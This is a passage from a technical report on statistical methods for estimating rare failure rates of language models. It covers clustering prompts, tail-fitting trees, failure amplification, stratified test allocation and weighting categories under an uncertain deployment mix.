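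### Clustering the prompts

The developer can group prompts without using their scores, by computing an embedding of each prompt and clustering the embeddings with k-means. This algorithm assigns each embedding to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats. The developer then compares how often the scores in each cluster pass the threshold, and by how much.

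Anthropic's *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) is a system of this kind for real conversations. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. The system clusters embeddings of the answers, and a model then names the clusters and arranges them in a hierarchy. On 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics, the system recovered the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing.

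The question determines what the clusters can separate. Clusters based on the task would put a query and its paraphrase together, even where the wording changes the chance of harm. Tamkin and colleagues also gave each conversation a concern score from 1 to 5 and compared each cluster's mean score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged (the correlation was 0.71). This showed where the classifiers missed whole types of content, such as translations of sexually explicit text. Comparing averages would not show which cluster has the heaviest tail, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding something as rare as a single case of extreme misuse.

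Anthropic's Clio tool is now called Anthropic Insights, according to an August 2026 update to its original announcement, *Clio* (2024). Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups each used the tool to study about 250,000 conversations. A poorly worded question could produce misleading categories, and the groups could not read the conversations to catch the error. They first tested their questions on WildChat, but some that worked there gave misleading results on Claude conversations. Categories that a developer finds in a test set could fail in deployment for the same reason.

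Clustering also spreads the exceedances thinly. If 10,000 prompts fall into 200 clusters, each has two or three scores above the 95th percentile. Yoshida, Momoki and Kawano (2026), in *Structural grouping of extreme value models via graph fused lasso*, merge clusters as part of the tail fit. From the GPD log-likelihood of all clusters they subtract

λ Σ v_jk |ξ_j − ξ_k|

which makes many of the shapes exactly equal. Each cluster keeps its own scale. The sum covers only pairs that the analyst links in advance, since 1,000 clusters have about 500,000 pairs. For prompts, a developer could link clusters with neighbouring embeddings. The weight v_jk drops to zero if separate fits give two clusters very different shapes, which keeps unlike clusters apart.

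Yoshida and colleagues applied the method to 996 rainfall sites in Japan. Most prompt clusters would have far less data than a rainfall site, which matters because the weights depend on the separate fits. With 50 exceedances in each of two clusters, the difference between their estimated shapes has a standard error of 0.2 even when the true shapes are both zero, so the method might not merge clusters that belong together.

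### Working back from the failures

A developer can instead cluster the failures and look for what those in each cluster have in common. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of language models working in teams, had GPT-4o-mini describe what went wrong in 700 failed conversations, without suggesting any types of failure. K-means then grouped the descriptions into 16 themes. Each theme's name had to refer to a concrete behaviour, such as moving without confirming the layout.

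Themes like that one describe what the model did. A category has to be based on something the developer can observe before the model responds, because otherwise the developer can't measure its share of use. So the developer has to compare the prompts behind each theme with the prompts that caused no failure. For example, if 30% of failures involve tools, the developer needs to know what share of all prompts involve tools to tell whether failures are more common when they do.

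Chen and Zhou turn this comparison into a regression. By Bayes' rule,

P(Y > y | x) / P(Y > y) = (share of x among scores above y) / (share of x among all prompts)

They model the ratio as a function of the covariates. With an exponential form, exp(x′β), and the k highest scores out of n, they choose β to minimize

(1/n) Σ_all exp(xᵢ′β) − (1/k) Σ_top k xᵢ′β + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

In effect, the fit reweights all the prompts until their average features match those of the k highest-scoring prompts, and the penalty removes features that matter little. The error depends on k rather than on the total number of prompts, n, so adding prompts reduces it only if they include more high-scoring ones.

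The model assumes that the ratio settles to a constant as y rises, but this assumption fails in the two-category example. In the test of 200,000 prompts, category B accounts for 1% of the scores above the threshold, the same as its share of prompts, but about 11% (8 of 75) of the scores more than 5 above the threshold. A developer should therefore compute the ratio at several levels of y.

When there are very few failures, they nearly always share some feature. Suppose a developer has five failures and 100 independent features, each present in 20% of prompts and none related to failure. There is about a 49% chance that at least four of the five failures share one of those features. Near misses help because a test produces many more of them than failures.

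The clusters can also miss some types of failure. *LOGOS* (2025) compared automatically found clusters with a known list of failure types, and no cluster matched conversation resets or withheld information. *ProbeLLM* (2026) found that the failures of newer Mistral and GPT models form fewer, tighter clusters, some in niches as narrow as hyperfine splitting, a topic in atomic physics. Tight clusters are easier to describe, but a random test is less likely to include any prompts from such a narrow niche.

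A developer with access to the training data can also group errors by the training examples that influenced them, as *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) does.

### Splitting by tail likelihood

*Generalized Pareto Regression Trees for extreme events analysis* describes how a regression tree can search for tail differences directly. For each feature and each possible cut-off, the algorithm fits one generalized Pareto distribution on each side and adds the two log-likelihoods. It keeps the split with the highest total, then repeats the search within each part. Once the tree is large, the algorithm removes leaves that improve the fit by less than a penalty λ. The analyst chooses λ by cross-validation or on a separate test sample.

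The likelihood covers only exceedances, so the tree cannot find a category that differs only in how often it passes the threshold. The developer has to check for such categories separately. The method's theory also assumes a heavy tail.

The tree also needs a lot of data. In one simulation, the true shape was 0.5, 1 or 1.5, depending on one covariate. The mean squared error of the estimated shape was 0.290 with 100 exceedances, 0.129 with 250 and 0.050 with 2,500. Setting the shape to 1 everywhere would have given an error of 0.125, so the tree did better only with more than 250 exceedances. In an application to 1,100 costly floods in France, the tree had six leaves, with shapes from 0.24 to 1. The leaf with the lowest shape held 3% of the floods, or about 33, so its shape has a standard error of about 0.2.

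### Descriptions from a language model

Clustering and trees can use only the features or embeddings the developer supplies, but a language model can propose new features in words. *Calliope* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) does this for topics, without embeddings. A model writes a summary and a few keywords for each conversation. It then proposes a list of topics from the most common keywords, assigns each summary to a topic, and repeats the process within each topic.

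Common keywords are the wrong input for finding rare failures. The version of Calliope with formal privacy guarantees also adds noise to the counts and drops rare keywords. A developer could instead show the model the highest-scoring prompts and a random sample of the others, and ask what distinguishes the two groups. The model would then label whether new prompts match each description, and the developer would compare the tails of the score distributions for prompts that match and prompts that don't. This adaptation seems to be untested.

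A description also has to be clear enough to apply consistently. Cohen and colleagues check this by showing a judge several conversations from one cluster and asking it to pick the cluster's description from a list. A developer should run the same check before using a description as a category. When there are few failures, the model can explain coincidences as fluently as real patterns, so a plausible description is not evidence that the pattern is real.

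### Amplifying rare failures

All of these searches work better with more failures. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) produce more failures by reversing the training that made them rare. In their main example, they fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to write code that compares secret tokens using a function that always takes the same time. A failure is code that uses an ordinary equality test instead, because the test's running time can leak information about the secret.

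Let p_M be the next-token probabilities before the fine-tuning and p_N those after it. For next token u and preceding text h, the amplified model is

log p_α(u | h) = log p_M(u | h) + α[log p_M(u | h) − log p_N(u | h)] − log Z_α(h)

where Z_α makes the probabilities sum to 1. Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model and α = 0 the original. Larger values push further in the direction away from the fine-tuning, and failures become common.

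The "locate" step chooses the strength α and keeps the prompts fixed. Reichherzer and colleagues sample responses at a range of strengths, typically 128 at each, and measure how far the output has moved from the original model's, which requires no labels. This distance levels off as failures come to dominate the responses, so its curve indicates the range of strengths where the log failure rate still rises nearly linearly. They pick the highest strength in that range, α*.

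They then draw 1,024 fresh responses at α* and label them, which gives a failure rate P*. The same batch gives the slope s of the line. For each failed response, they compute how fast its log-probability changes with α, and s is the average. The estimate for a target strength β, such as −1 for the fine-tuned model, is

log P(β) = log P* + (β − α*)·s

Across 41 targets, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of rates counted directly, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. The rarest failures occurred a few times in 100,000 responses. The largest errors were an estimate eight times too low and one five times too high. The method gave no estimate for one pair of models, where it would have been up to 71 times too high, but the team added the rule that excluded this pair after seeing its directly counted rates. In another comparison, on 32 targets that each involved a single short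 expression of code, ALE's median error was a factor of 1.35, compared with 2.11 for Pernice and Aranguri's approach, which fits a line through four strengths and used the same number of labels.

The evidence covers one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. The method requires the token probabilities of both versions of the model. Each short-code case also took about 3,600 responses, so a developer could apply the method to selected prompts, but it would be impractical for a whole test set.

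ALE estimates how often a given prompt fails, which can separate prompts that look equally safe in ordinary sampling. Building categories from the amplified failures is riskier. For three of the 12 targets that involved writing whole functions, at most 12% of the target model's failures matched a program among the amplified ones. Two of those three rate estimates were still accurate to within a factor of 1.4, but clustering the amplified failures would have missed most of the target model's failures.

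### Separate data for discovery and estimation

A search can find categories even when none exist. Suppose every group of prompts has 50 exceedances drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the failure level is 10 above the threshold. The developer picks the group with the highest mean and estimates its failure rate from the same data. The table shows the typical result, assuming the groups are independent.

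| Groups searched | Mean exceedance of the highest group | Estimated failure rate, same data | Estimated failure rate, fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.27 | 9 times too high | about right |
| 100 | 1.38 | 16 times too high | about right |
| 1,000 | 1.52 | 30 times too high | about right |

A test that didn't account for picking the highest of 20 groups would give that group a one-sided p-value of about 0.03. Fresh data remove the bias from that selection but not the random error, which is still a factor of about four with 50 exceedances.

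The error in the overall rate depends on the deployment mix. If each of 20 groups makes up 5% of use, separating the highest one and pooling the rest gives an overall estimate only 1.25 times too high. If that group makes up half of deployment, the estimate is almost five times too high. The error is much smaller when there is a large real difference between groups. Nearly every such search would pick a group with a true mean of 2 because its rate really is higher.

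The developer should divide the prompts before looking at the scores, use one part to find categories and fix the rule that assigns prompts to them, then fit each category's tail on the other part. Variations on one template must stay in the same part, or chance patterns in the first part will reappear in the second. The developer should also use only the first part to choose a tree's penalty or decide which description to keep. Clusters based on embeddings alone use no scores, so the developer can fit the tails of all of them on the full data, but singling out the worst cluster afterwards reintroduces selection bias.

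With an even split, the standard errors of the final estimates are about 1.4 times as large as with all the data. This increase is usually small compared with the errors in the table.

### Categories missing from the search

These methods can't find a category that is absent from the prompts they search. If a category makes up one in 10,000 uses, a random sample of 10,000 prompts has a 37% chance of missing it. Amplification doesn't help because it changes the model's responses, not the prompts.

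Real conversations are a larger source, and clustering them without severity scores is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost at about $49 per 100,000 conversations. But a sample of 250,000 would include only about 25 from this category. That may be too few for Clio to show as a cluster, since *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on Clio's privacy, gives 50 as an example of the minimum size. Anthropic drops that minimum in its own safety investigations, but Tamkin and colleagues caution that even then Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

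New features bring kinds of prompts that earlier logs don't contain. In October 2024, when Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, it ran Clio on the resulting conversations because it could not foresee every risk. A developer can do something similar by clustering test prompts and recent conversations together. If a cluster contains conversations but no test prompts, its failure rate is unknown, and the developer should report the rate as unknown instead of assigning the cluster the average.

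## Dividing test samples between categories

After choosing categories, a developer has to decide how many prompts to test from each. A random sample of 10,000 uses would contain only about 100 prompts from category B, which makes up 1% of use. The developer can instead set the number of test prompts n_k for each category and estimate the overall failure rate as Σ_k w_k r̂_k, where r̂_k is the estimate of category k's failure rate r_k. The weights w_k still come from real use, so testing extra prompts from B makes the estimate more precise without counting B's failures too heavily.

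### The best split for counting failures

In most designs, the variance of the overall estimate has the form Σ_k a_k/n_k, where a_k measures how much uncertainty category k contributes. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, show how to minimize such a sum for a fixed total of n prompts. They add a term λ(Σ_k n_k − n) for the budget and set the derivative with respect to each n_k to zero. This gives a_k/n_k² = λ, and therefore

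n_k = n · √a_k / Σ_j √a_j

If the developer averages the results within each category, then a_k = w_k²S_k², where S_k is the standard deviation of a single result. The best n_k is proportional to w_k S_k. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. For pass/fail results, S_k² = r_k(1 − r_k), which is almost exactly r_k when failures are rare, so the rule becomes

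n_k ∝ w_k √r_k

In the two-category example, A's failure rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and B's is 2.8 × 10⁻⁵. The rule assigns about 30% of the test prompts to B. This split needs about a tenth as many prompts as a random sample for the same precision, but reducing the standard error to 35% of the overall failure rate still takes 2.9 million prompts.

### The best split for extrapolated tails

Extrapolation changes the best split because its errors grow with distance from the data. Measure z from the threshold, so that z = 15, and suppose that category k has exponential exceedances with mean σ_k. Its failure rate is then r_k = p_k · exp(−z/σ_k), where p_k is the share of prompts that pass the threshold. As before, extrapolation multiplies the relative standard error of the estimated mean, 1/√(n_k p_k), by z/σ_k. Ignoring the much smaller error in p_k, this gives

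a_k = (w_k r_k z/σ_k)² / p_k

n_k ∝ w_k r_k (z/σ_k) / √p_k

The allocation now depends on the failure rate itself instead of its square root, which favors the dangerous category much more. The magnification factor z/σ_k favors A, since it is 15 for A and 7.5 for B. On balance, B should get about 90% of the prompts. The table shows four ways to divide 10,000 prompts.

| Split | Prompts from B | Exceedances from B | Standard error, relative to the overall failure rate |
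|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use | 100 | 5 | over 300% |
| Best for counting failures | 3,000 | 150 | 58% |
| Equal | 5,000 | 250 | 45% |
| Best for extrapolated tails | 9,010 | 451 | 35% |

Extrapolation with the best split therefore needs about 1/290 as many prompts as counting for the same precision. Most of that advantage depends on knowing that the tails are exponential. If the developer also has to estimate both shapes, extrapolation needs about 11 times as many prompts for the same precision, and B's best share falls to 80%. A needs a larger share because its failure level is farther out relative to its scale, so an error in the shape distorts its estimate more.

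If tests cost more in some categories than in others, the developer should divide the result of either rule for category k by √c_k, where c_k is the cost of one test from that category. For instance, if B consists of long agent sessions that each cost 25 times as much as a prompt from A, B's share of the tests falls from 90% to 65%.

### Learning the split during the test

Both rules require the failure rates that the test is supposed to estimate. Small errors in estimating the tail can greatly change the split. If the developer believed that B's mean exceedance was 1.5 instead of 2, the tail rule would assign B half of the prompts. If the developer believed it was 1.2, the rule would assign B only 9%, and the test would need almost nine times as many prompts as with the best split.

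One remedy is to run a small pilot test and use its results to divide the remaining prompts between categories. Choi and colleagues audit ten outputs from each category. If X of m outputs are correct, they estimate the category's accuracy as (X + ½)/(m + 1), which keeps the estimated variance above zero even when all ten are correct. They then assign the remaining audits in proportion to each category's number of untested outputs times its estimated standard deviation.

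A pilot that counts failures works for ordinary errors but not for rare ones. If every category passes all ten of its pilot prompts, each gets the same smoothed failure rate of 4.5%, and the second stage divides the prompts almost exactly in proportion to use. For rare failures, the pilot has to measure exceedances, and 200 prompts from B would give about ten exceedances. If A's tail is known, an estimate of B's mean that is one standard error too low would assign B 29% of the remaining prompts, and one that is one standard error too high would assign it 98%. The low estimate makes the required test 2.8 times as large, while the high one makes it only 1.3 times as large. A developer who is unsure should therefore test more prompts from the category that looks more dangerous.

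Reusing the pilot results in the final estimate can introduce bias. If B's first few exceedances happen to be small, B gets few further prompts, so its low estimate is less likely to be corrected. Choi and colleagues avoid this by using the second-stage average to represent all outputs outside the pilot. When the pilot is a tiny fraction of all uses, this is nearly the same as estimating the failure rate from the second stage alone.

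Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, update the split after every test instead of once. One more prompt from category k reduces its term in the variance by

w_k²S_k²/n_k − w_k²S_k²/(n_k + 1) = w_k²S_k² / [n_k(n_k + 1)]

If the developer knew each S_k, choosing the largest reduction every time would give the best possible split for any budget. Since S_k is unknown, their algorithm begins with at least two tests per category and then repeats three steps:

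1. For each category, draw a plausible variance from a posterior distribution based on the results so far.
2. Compute the reduction for each category using the drawn variance.
3. Test one prompt from the category with the largest reduction, and update its posterior.

This is a form of Thompson sampling, in which a decision-maker acts on a random draw from current beliefs instead of a single best estimate. A category with few results has a wide posterior, so the variance drawn for it is sometimes high, and the category then gets another test. Morikawa and colleagues prove that each category's share of the tests converges to its Neyman share if the number of categories is fixed and every category has a positive, finite variance.

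The algorithm was compared with other rules on two simulated populations and on real comments from CivilComments, where the task was to estimate a text classifier's error rate. In the table, a value of 1 means the same mean squared error as Neyman allocation with known variances. The greedy rule chooses the next test using the current best estimate of each variance.

| Rule | Simulated pass/fail errors, 100 to 2,000 tests | CivilComments, 2,000 tests |
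|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1.36–1.49 | 1.21 |
| Pilot, then one reallocation | 3.8–38 | 15.7 |
| Greedy | 4.7–79 | 33.6 |
| TS-Neyman | 0.99–1.14 | 1.08 |

The pilot and greedy rules did badly because their small pilots often contained no errors from a category. That category's estimated variance is then zero, and the greedy rule never returns to it. An equal split was much safer than either rule. However, these experiments had error rates between 2% and 35%. If no test has failed yet in any category, the posterior variance in TS-Neyman comes entirely from the prior and shrinks as 1/n_k. Equalizing the reductions across categories then makes n_k proportional to w_k^(2/3), so B would get between 4% and 5% of the tests however dangerous it was.

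A developer could adapt the algorithm by drawing each category's mean exceedance from its posterior and using the tail version of a_k to compute the reduction. B could then receive more prompts because of its high scores alone, before it has any failures. This version is untested. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests another adaptive rule on code models, favoring categories with high estimated failure rates and high uncertainty. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts for a related decision, choosing which of two models would generate test prompts.

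### Borrowing the split from a smaller model

A developer can also predict which categories are most variable from the behaviour of a cheaper model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, ask a small model each question ten times and measure how much the meanings of its answers differ. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one category, and the rest go into four categories of equal size. The method then assigns tests of the larger model in proportion to

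N_k · (√(c_k(1 − c_k)) + δ)

where N_k is the number of questions in the category, c_k is the average share of the small model's answers that agree with its most common one, and δ = 0.75. The square root stands in for the unknown standard deviation of the larger model's errors. The constant δ keeps a category from losing nearly all of its tests when the small model always agrees with itself.

The team compared five ways of dividing test samples between categories on MMLU-Redux, a benchmark of academic questions, using Qwen-3.5 2B to predict the errors of Qwen-3.5 9B. The table gives the mean squared error relative to that of a simple random sample, averaged over sample sizes of 50 to 800 questions.

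| Split | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Equal | 90.9% |
| In proportion to size | 91.4% |
| In proportion to the square root of size | 86.3% |
| Based on the smaller model | 83.7% |
| Neyman with the true standard deviations | 82.8% |

Across four benchmarks, the method matched the precision of random sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels. Five categories worked slightly better than two or eight. At a budget of 100, the split based on the smaller model beat Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations (80.7% versus 85.7%). A real advantage of that size is implausible, so differences of a few points at a single budget are probably simulation noise.

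The gains are modest because the errors are common. Even a perfect split reduced the mean squared error by only 17%. Choi and colleagues found a similarly small gain when they estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, which was 80.5%. With 200 labels and categories based on the model's stated confidence, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points for a proportional split and 2.41 for Neyman allocation. An equal split did much worse, at 4.56 points, because it used too many labels on small categories.

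The constant δ would also remove most of the benefit for rare failures. The square root is never above 0.5, so the factor in brackets ranges only from 0.75 to 1.25. This formula could assign B at most 1.7% of the test prompts, even with a perfect warning about B, compared with 90% under the tail rule.

### Moving toward failures without fixed categories

Choosing n_k in advance is a simple form of importance sampling. The developer draws prompts from category k with probability n_k/n instead of w_k, then multiplies each result by w_k·n/n_k to correct for the difference. Other methods change the sampling probabilities of individual features or prompts. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that neither approach is always better. Fixed categories are robust when they capture real differences, while importance sampling is efficient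 when failures are rare and a reliable score predicts them.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, learned the sampling probabilities with the cross-entropy method. They turned nine school mathematics problems into templates with variable names and numbers, each with about 100,000 versions. The method first draws every value with equal probability and finds the versions that the model gets wrong. It then raises the probability of values that are common among the errors, and repeats this for ten rounds. In the final distribution, 10% to 50% of the draws still come from the original equal-probability distribution, which limits the weight of any single result.

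This works when errors share a simple feature. Kim and colleagues count an error when the most common of several answers to a question is wrong. For gpt-oss-20b, 82% of the errors on one template occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on another template, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many runs as the method to reach the same precision. That was by far the largest gain. With the largest number of answers per question and 10% of draws from the original distribution, the median gain across 17 pairs of model and template was about 4.6, and the smallest was 1.0. With only four answers per question, the gain of 156 fell to 1.06, because random slips then made up more of the errors.

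The method also needs to find some failures before it can update its probabilities. At a failure rate of one in a million, a round of 100,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, and ten rounds together have a 37% chance. A developer with a severity score could start from near misses instead. The developer would also need prompts with adjustable parts and known probabilities, which templates have but real conversations usually don't.

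The staged sampling that Eshra and colleagues use for very long and repetitive answers does start from near misses. Their method, RARETRAP, tests 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 with the highest severity scores. It then makes small random changes to those prompts, rejecting any change that brings the score below the lowest of the 100, until it again has 1,000. Each repetition reaches a level that about one in ten prompts from the previous level exceeds. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, three repetitions reached a population in which 335 of 1,000 prompts produced answers of at least 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability is

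0.1³ × 0.335 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁴

This took 3,700 tests. Direct sampling with that many tests would produce only about one such answer. In all four checks against direct sampling, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval. Eshra and colleagues make no claim about accuracy at much smaller probabilities.

These probabilities hold only for RARETRAP's synthetic prompts. The method draws 200 random numbers and converts them into 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a second language model, so the prompts are not a sample of what users write. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the probability of a 20,000-token answer was 55% with Nemotron's vocabulary and 0.9% with a small Qwen model's. Eshra and colleagues state that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. A developer can use the results to compare models on the same synthetic prompts, but cannot include them in the sum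 over categories.

Staged sampling can also miss a small category. In the two-category example, the 100 prompts kept from the first 1,000 would include about one from B on average, and none 37% of the time. If they included none, later stages could find B only if small changes turned prompts from A into prompts from B. Running the stages separately in each category would avoid this, but the developer would need a way to change prompts that preserves each category's real distribution.

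*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to responses to one fixed prompt. The method pauses the model at several points while it writes, groups the partial responses by how likely they seem to end in failure, and copies or drops responses so that it continues the same number from each group. Each partial response carries a weight that corrects for the copying and dropping, so the estimate is unbiased for any choice of groups. Like the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues, this method can measure a prompt's elicitation probability more efficiently than ordinary sampling, but it does not determine how many prompts to test from each category.

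### Categories with no observed failures

When none of the n_k prompts tested from a category fails, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the category's failure rate is below about 3/n_k, as with the clean test of 1,000 prompts, but should not estimate the rate as zero. For a million samples with no errors, Kim and colleagues report an upper limit of 5.3 in a million rather than 3 in a million because they use a 99% two-sided interval. A developer who wants bounds for ten categories that all hold together with 95% confidence can also use 5.3/n_k for each category.

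Adding up these bounds, weighted by use, gives a needlessly high limit on the overall rate. If no prompt in any category fails, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the overall failure rate is below

3 · max_k(w_k/n_k)

If the overall rate were higher than the bound, we would expect more than three failures in the test, so the chance of seeing none would be below 5%. The bound is lowest, at 3/n, when n_k is proportional to w_k. With 10,000 prompts, that is 3 in 10,000. The tail rule leaves only about 990 prompts for A, which raises the bound to 3 in 1,000.

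The split that makes extrapolation most precise therefore makes the guarantee that needs no tail model ten times weaker. In a related result, Choi and colleagues find that Neyman allocation minimizes the variance of accuracy estimates, while a proportional split minimizes an error bound that holds whatever the accuracy in each category.

### Minimum samples and uncertain weights

Morikawa and colleagues warn that optimizing a single average can leave too few tests for groups that matter for other reasons, and recommend a minimum for each category. For tail estimates, the minimum should be a number of exceedances. With a 95th-percentile threshold, it takes 400 prompts to get the 20 exceedances that Belzile and Davison suggest as a minimum for any fit. A minimum often adds little variance to the overall estimate. In the two-category example, raising A from about 990 prompts to 2,000 increases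 that variance by only 6% and halves the bound that applies when no prompt fails.

The developer may also be uncertain about the deployment mix when dividing the prompts. Suppose two categories have equally uncertain tails and each could make up anywhere from 20% to 80% of use. If the developer assumes an 80/20 mix and splits the prompts to match, the relative variance is 1.0 if the assumption is right but 3.25 if the shares are reversed. With an equal split, it is at most 1.36 for any mix in the range.

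More generally, the developer can list the plausible mixes, compute Σ_k a_k/n_k for each, and choose the split that makes the largest of these values as small as possible. If the weights span a range, the developer only needs to check the extreme mixes, because the variance is a convex function of the weights. If B could make up between 0.5% and 5% of use, the worst case for the tail estimate is 5%, and the best split gives B 98% of the prompts. If B's share turns out to be 1%, this split's variance is 30% higher than that of the best split for a 1% share.

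With 10,000 prompts, however, this leaves only about 200 for A, which yield about ten exceedances. Raising A to the minimum of 400 prompts adds 1% to the worst-case variance and provides some protection if A's tail is heavier than the developer assumed when choosing the split.

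## Weighting the categories when the deployment mix is uncertain

A well-divided test gives a failure rate for each category, but the overall rate also depends on how much use each category gets, which nobody can observe before release. In the two-category example, even if the developer knows both tails exactly, the overall failure rate could be 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ or 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, depending on whether category B makes up 0.5% or 5% of use.

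### Where the weights come from

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In 1993 John Musa described the operational profile, a list of the things users do with a program and the probability of each. Slides by Musa (1999) give the example of a telephone system, where the probability is 0.18 for an answered voice call without a pager, 0.17 for an unanswered one, and 0.15 for a fax.

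A profile can also describe sequences of actions. In *Markov Chain Model for Statistical Software Testing*, Whittaker and Thomason (1994) represent use as a chain of states with a probability for each move between states. They prefer to take these probabilities from the software's intended function and from the use of earlier versions or prototypes, but note that often no source has complete information. This kind of model could suit agent sessions, because a developer may know how often an agent deletes a file after reading one without knowing what share of sessions include a deletion.

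For a language model, the best source of category weights is usually recent traffic from the previous model, which the developer can sort into categories without scoring any responses. But privacy rules and technical limits often exclude part of the traffic, and that part may contain different tasks. A beta test shows how people use the new features, but its users are volunteers and probably more expert than later ones. Outside researchers have only public chat logs, which may be years old. For a product with no predecessor, the developer has to ask experts, and a range reflects their uncertainty more honestly than a single number.

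The weights must use the same unit as the failure rates. If sessions with tools make up 1% of sessions but each contain 20 times as many responses as other sessions, they account for 17% of responses. A developer who multiplies a failure rate per response by a share of sessions would give sessions with tools a weight of 1% instead of 17%.

Sometimes the developer knows what share of sessions has each feature but not what share has each combination of features. If 2% of sessions are in Thai and 10% use tools, Thai sessions with tools make up 0.2% of use if the two features are independent. Without that assumption, the share could be anything from zero to 2%. This uncertainty matters most when the combination is the dangerous category.

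### Post-stratification

Pollsters whose sample contains too few young people use census population shares to give each young respondent more weight, a method called post-stratification. The weighted sum Σ_k w_k r̂_k applies the same method to failure rates, with weights from outside the test.

The method assumes that prompts within a category fail as often in use as in the test. Let w_k and r_k be the assumed weights and the failure rates under test conditions, and let w′_k and r′_k be the real weights and failure rates in deployment. The difference between the real overall rate and the estimate is

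R′ − R = Σ_k (w′_k − w_k)·r_k + Σ_k w′_k·(r′_k − r_k)

The first sum is the error from wrong weights, which better usage data can remove. The second sum comes from changes within categories, such as the spread of a dangerous wording, or from differences between the test and the real product, such as a simulated search tool that never returns an error. Reweighting cannot remove the second sum.

Finer categories can move error from the second sum to the first. If the developer makes the dangerous wording its own category, a change in its frequency becomes a change in the weights. But the developer then needs to know how common that wording is and have enough exceedances to fit its tail.

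### Putting a distribution on the weights

The Dirichlet distribution is a standard choice for uncertain shares that must add up to 1. The developer sets an expected share m_k for each category and a concentration α₀, which measures how firmly to believe those shares:

(w₁, …, w_K) ~ Dirichlet(α₀m₁, …, α₀m_K)

For fixed failure rates, the overall rate then has

mean = Σ_k m_k r_k

variance = [Σ_k m_k r_k² − (Σ_k m_k r_k)²]/(α₀ + 1)

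The mean does not depend on α₀, so uncertainty about the weights widens the range without changing the expected rate. The numerator of the variance measures how much failure rates differ between categories. It is zero if all categories have the same failure rate, in which case the weights don't matter.

In the two-category example, with an expected share of 1% for B, the results are as follows.

| α₀ | 90% range for B's share | 90% range for failures per 100 million uses |
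|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% to 3.0% | 3 to 84 |
| 400 | 0.3% to 1.9% | 11 to 55 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.6% | 17 to 45 |

The developer should base α₀ on how much the shares changed between past releases. If the standard deviation of B's share across releases is about half its average, α₀ should be about 400. Setting α₀ to the number of logged conversations would be a mistake, because the logs describe the use of the old model. With a million logged conversations, B's share would appear certain to within about 2% of its value.

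A single α₀ may not suit every category. With α₀ = 400, a category that makes up half of use has a standard deviation of only 5% of its share. The Dirichlet distribution also makes every pair of shares negatively correlated, but a new tool could increase tool use in Thai and Korean together. In such cases, the developer can draw whole mixes from past months or from written scenarios.

### The highest and lowest rate

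A developer with no basis for a distribution over deployment mixes can still bound the overall rate by setting a range for each category's share. Because the rate is linear in the weights, its highest and lowest values occur at extreme mixes. To find the highest, the developer starts every category at its minimum share and gives the remaining use to the category with the highest failure rate until that category reaches its maximum share, then to the next highest, and so on.

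Suppose ten categories each usually make up 10% of use, but any share could fall to 5% or rise to 20%. The minimum shares add up to 50%. The overall failure rate is highest when the other 50% is used to raise the three categories with the highest failure rates to 20% each and the fourth to 10%, while the rest stay at 5%. Setting all ten to 20% would give a needlessly high bound, since the shares would add up to 200%.

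If the mix could be anything, the upper bound is the failure rate of the worst category. In the example that is 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, about 95 times the estimate for a 1% share. Bishop (2002) does something similar for conventional programs in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*. He rescales a bound on the failure rate according to how often users run each segment of code, and in some cases derives a maximum that holds for any change of profile. For prompts, even the worst category's rate is a bound only if behaviour within that category stays the same.

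### Weight error and scale error

If the developer publishes a sensitivity table, readers who disagree about future use can apply their own assumptions. This one gives failures per 100 million uses for several values of category B's share of uses and B's mean exceedance. In the example, B's mean exceedance is 2, with a standard error of 0.2 at 100 exceedances.

| B's share of use | Mean 1.8 | Mean 2.0 | Mean 2.2 |
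|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8 | 15 | 29 |
| 1% | 14 | 29 | 56 |
| 2% | 26 | 57 | 111 |
| 5% | 62 | 140 | 275 |

The failure rate is linear in each category's share but depends on the category's mean through an exponential. Doubling B's share doubles its contribution, while doubling its mean from 2 to 4 would multiply its contribution by 43. As before, a small relative error in B's mean becomes a relative error 7.5 times as large in its contribution. A relative error in its share carries over unchanged.

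Weights can still be the larger problem, because a developer may know a share only to within a factor of several. Let c be the standard deviation of the logarithm of B's share. With exponential tails, weight error exceeds scale error when the number of exceedances from B is more than

(7.5/c)²

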